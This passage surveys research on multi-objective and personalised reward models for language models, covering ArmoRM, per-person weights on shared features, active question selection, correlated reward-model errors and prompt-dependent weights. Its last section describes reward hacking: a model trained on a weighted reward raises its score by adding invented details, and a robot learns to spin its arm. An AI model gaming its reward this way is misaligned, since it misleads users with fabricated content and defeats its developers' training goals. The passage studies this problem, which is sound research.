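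Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, learn the attributes from ratings instead. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They fitted these scores by linear regression to ratings from eight datasets. Ratings contain information that comparisons lose, because a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same choice as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM then learns from comparisons how to weight the 19 scores.

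### Shared features and personal weights

So far the weights describe an average person. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a single reward model can only side with the majority. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this example to argue for a separate weight vector $w_h$ for each person $h$:

$$r_h(x,y) = w_h\cdot\phi(x,y).$$

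*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposed almost the same method at about the same time. A network learns the features $\phi$ from many people's choices, along with a weight vector for each person. The developers then freeze the features and fit a new person's weights by logistic regression on that person's choices.

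The table shows how often the methods correctly predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data:

| Test | New people | Choices from each | One reward for everyone | Best other personal method | Personal weights on shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 500 simulated | 10 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 70.5% |
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
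| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM conversations | 643 real | About 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

In the first test, each simulated person liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model wasn't given these properties and learned 32 features of its own from 60,829 pairs of responses. With only five choices from a new user, its accuracy was 58.9%, lower than that of a single reward for everyone. It rose to 76.6% with 30 choices and 79.0% with 90.

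The method in the fifth column of that row refits the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each person. It hardly improved on the general model, which suggests that features can't separate people well if the network learned them from choices that weren't labeled by person. Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a person's choices to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024. Both predicted that person's other choices no better than chance, though newer models may well do better.

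Bose and colleagues chose the number of features, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. Their gain on PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with people from 75 countries, is surprisingly large given about four choices per person. This may be because they require each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which leaves less to learn. But with this constraint, the weights can't represent a person who dislikes what a feature rewards unless another feature rewards the opposite, nor can they represent differences in how consistently people choose.

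More choices per person can't make up for having too few people in the training data. In Barreto and colleagues' bound on the prediction error, the main term depends on

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(\frac{A}{n}+B\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of people, $n$ the number of choices from each, $A$ the average variation in the error within one person's choices, and $B$ the variation between people. Increasing $n$ shrinks only the first part. With a fixed budget of $mn$ choices, the bound is lowest when every choice comes from a different person, though a developer may not be able to recruit that many.

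### Asking the most useful questions

Shenfeld and colleagues choose which pair of responses to show next. After each answer they compute

$$H = \beta I + \sum_s \sigma'(w\cdot\Delta_s)\,\Delta_s\Delta_s^\top,$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the feature difference in question $s$, $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The next pair should have the largest $\sqrt{\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta}$, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose a person has answered ten questions in which the responses differed by one unit of detail and nothing else, and the weights are still close to zero. With $\beta = 1$, the uncertainty is 0.53 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs by one unit of factuality, so the program asks about factuality. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

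Their main data came from a language model playing 84 people, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. They compared their method with variational preference learning (VPL), which encodes a person's earlier choices as a hidden vector. After 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, their method scored 77%, 83% and 85%, and VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%. The paper's table calls these scores win rates, but its text describes them as a measure of how well the reward ranks responses. On PRISM, to which they added simulated choices, using more than six features helped little when each new user gave 40 answers.

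They also tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices, which the program used to learn that person's weights on features that came entirely from the simulated people. In the next 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is good evidence that the features also work for real people, but weaker evidence that the weights captured individual tastes, because an answer adjusted to what most volunteers liked might also have beaten the default.

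The learned features have no names and aren't unique. As with base tasks, a different set of features with the same span gives the same predictions with different weights. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label each feature after reading the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched traits the researchers had given the simulated people, but another equally accurate set of features might have received different labels.

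### Estimating weights from very few choices

Three papers from 2026 try to make personal weights more reliable when a person has made only a few choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticises earlier methods because they estimate each person's weights in isolation and without measuring uncertainty. *One Adapts to Any* learns a shared starting point for the weights, which a few choices can then adjust. In *Personalize at Test Time*, which concerns images, a person's weights are the sum of a shared vector and a personal deviation with a normal prior centred on zero. This works like a prior centred on a known reward estimate, so the shared vector matters most when a person has made few choices.

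### Existing reward models as features

Developers can also use existing reward models as features instead of training new ones, such as one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Each feature is then a known reward estimate. PersonalLLM simulates people this way, giving each a random set of weights on ten public reward models. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) similarly mixes pairs of ArmoRM's outputs to generate preferences for training.

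In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer such weights from a person's choices. Their method produces a probability distribution over the weights and uses its mean to merge language models that each specialise in one of the rewards. In simulations, intervals that should contain the true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated choices followed the method's own model and prior, so these results confirm the calculation but don't show that the intervals would be accurate for real people.

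Reward models also use very different scales. According to *reward-lens* (2026), the average score difference between a preferred and a rejected response is 4 to 10 units for the reward model Skywork but only 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If a developer gave the two equal weights without rescaling them, ArmoRM would have almost no influence.

### Correlated scores and shared errors

Adding more reward models helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten models has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.32. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.74, and adding more models could never reduce it below 0.71.

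Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models as stand-ins for people. The models agreed so often that the researchers had to discard every example in which two or fewer disagreed with the majority. This is only indirect evidence of shared errors, since models also agree when they are all correct. Wang and colleagues give a more specific example. Most of ArmoRM's 19 scores are highly correlated with verbosity, so any mixture with non-negative weights tends to favour long answers.

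Negative weights can sometimes remove a shared error. If one model's score is quality plus length, and another's is quality plus twice the length, then twice the first score minus the second equals quality alone. But this doubles any independent error in the first model, and it is impossible if both models overvalue length equally. These weights can be learned from people's choices only if those people don't overvalue length themselves.

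ArmoRM corrects for length bias by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Some long answers are better because they contain more useful detail, and the adjustment removes credit for that too. It may also leave a bias towards length in responses unlike those in the reference data.

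### Weights that depend on the prompt

Suppose one response is one unit more helpful than another but one unit less safe. For a maths question, a developer might want weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, so the first response scores 0.8 higher. For a dangerous request, the developer might want weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the second response scores 0.6 higher. With the average of the two sets of weights, the first response scores 0.1 higher in both cases, which is the wrong ranking for the dangerous request.

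ArmoRM therefore has a second network that sets the weights based on the prompt. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank pairs of responses correctly, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was trained from. Scores rose most on difficult chat prompts (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), but fell slightly on ordinary chat. ArmoRM also had more training data and the correction for verbosity, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from varying the weights.

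Flexible weights can be hard to adapt to a new person. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports a test with five simulated users and 50 examples for each. Two methods that combine several specialised networks became less accurate after adapting to a user, and a simpler method with fixed weights did better than either. The paper's own method, which also combines specialised networks but uses only a few at a time, did best. A person's weights can also stay the same across prompts if the features take the prompt into account, as those of Barreto and colleagues can. Each person then has a single list of weights, but the features are harder to interpret.

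### Optimising a faulty feature

A reward model that predicts choices well may still be a poor target for training, as with the robot that learned to spin its arm. One weakness of a weighted sum is that each extra unit of a feature adds the same amount to the reward, however much of that feature the response already has. With Go and colleagues' weights of 0.235 for detail and 0.187 for factuality, gaining one standard deviation of detail outweighs losing one standard deviation of factuality. If the other features don't change, a language model trained on this reward can increase it by adding invented details to an answer that was already long enough.

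Go and colleagues tested how badly this kind of optimisation goes wrong. They treated one reward model's scores as the true reward, trained other reward models on choices generated from those scores, and used the trained models to pick the best of an increasing number of responses. As the number of responses grew, the gap between a trained model's score and the true reward widened, but the gap was smaller for the attribute-based models and began to widen later. A small set of meaningful features therefore seems to offer some protection. However, picking the best of 256 responses optimises a reward less strongly than lengthy training can. The reference scores also came from a reward model, so the test couldn't detect errors that this model shared with the attribute scores.
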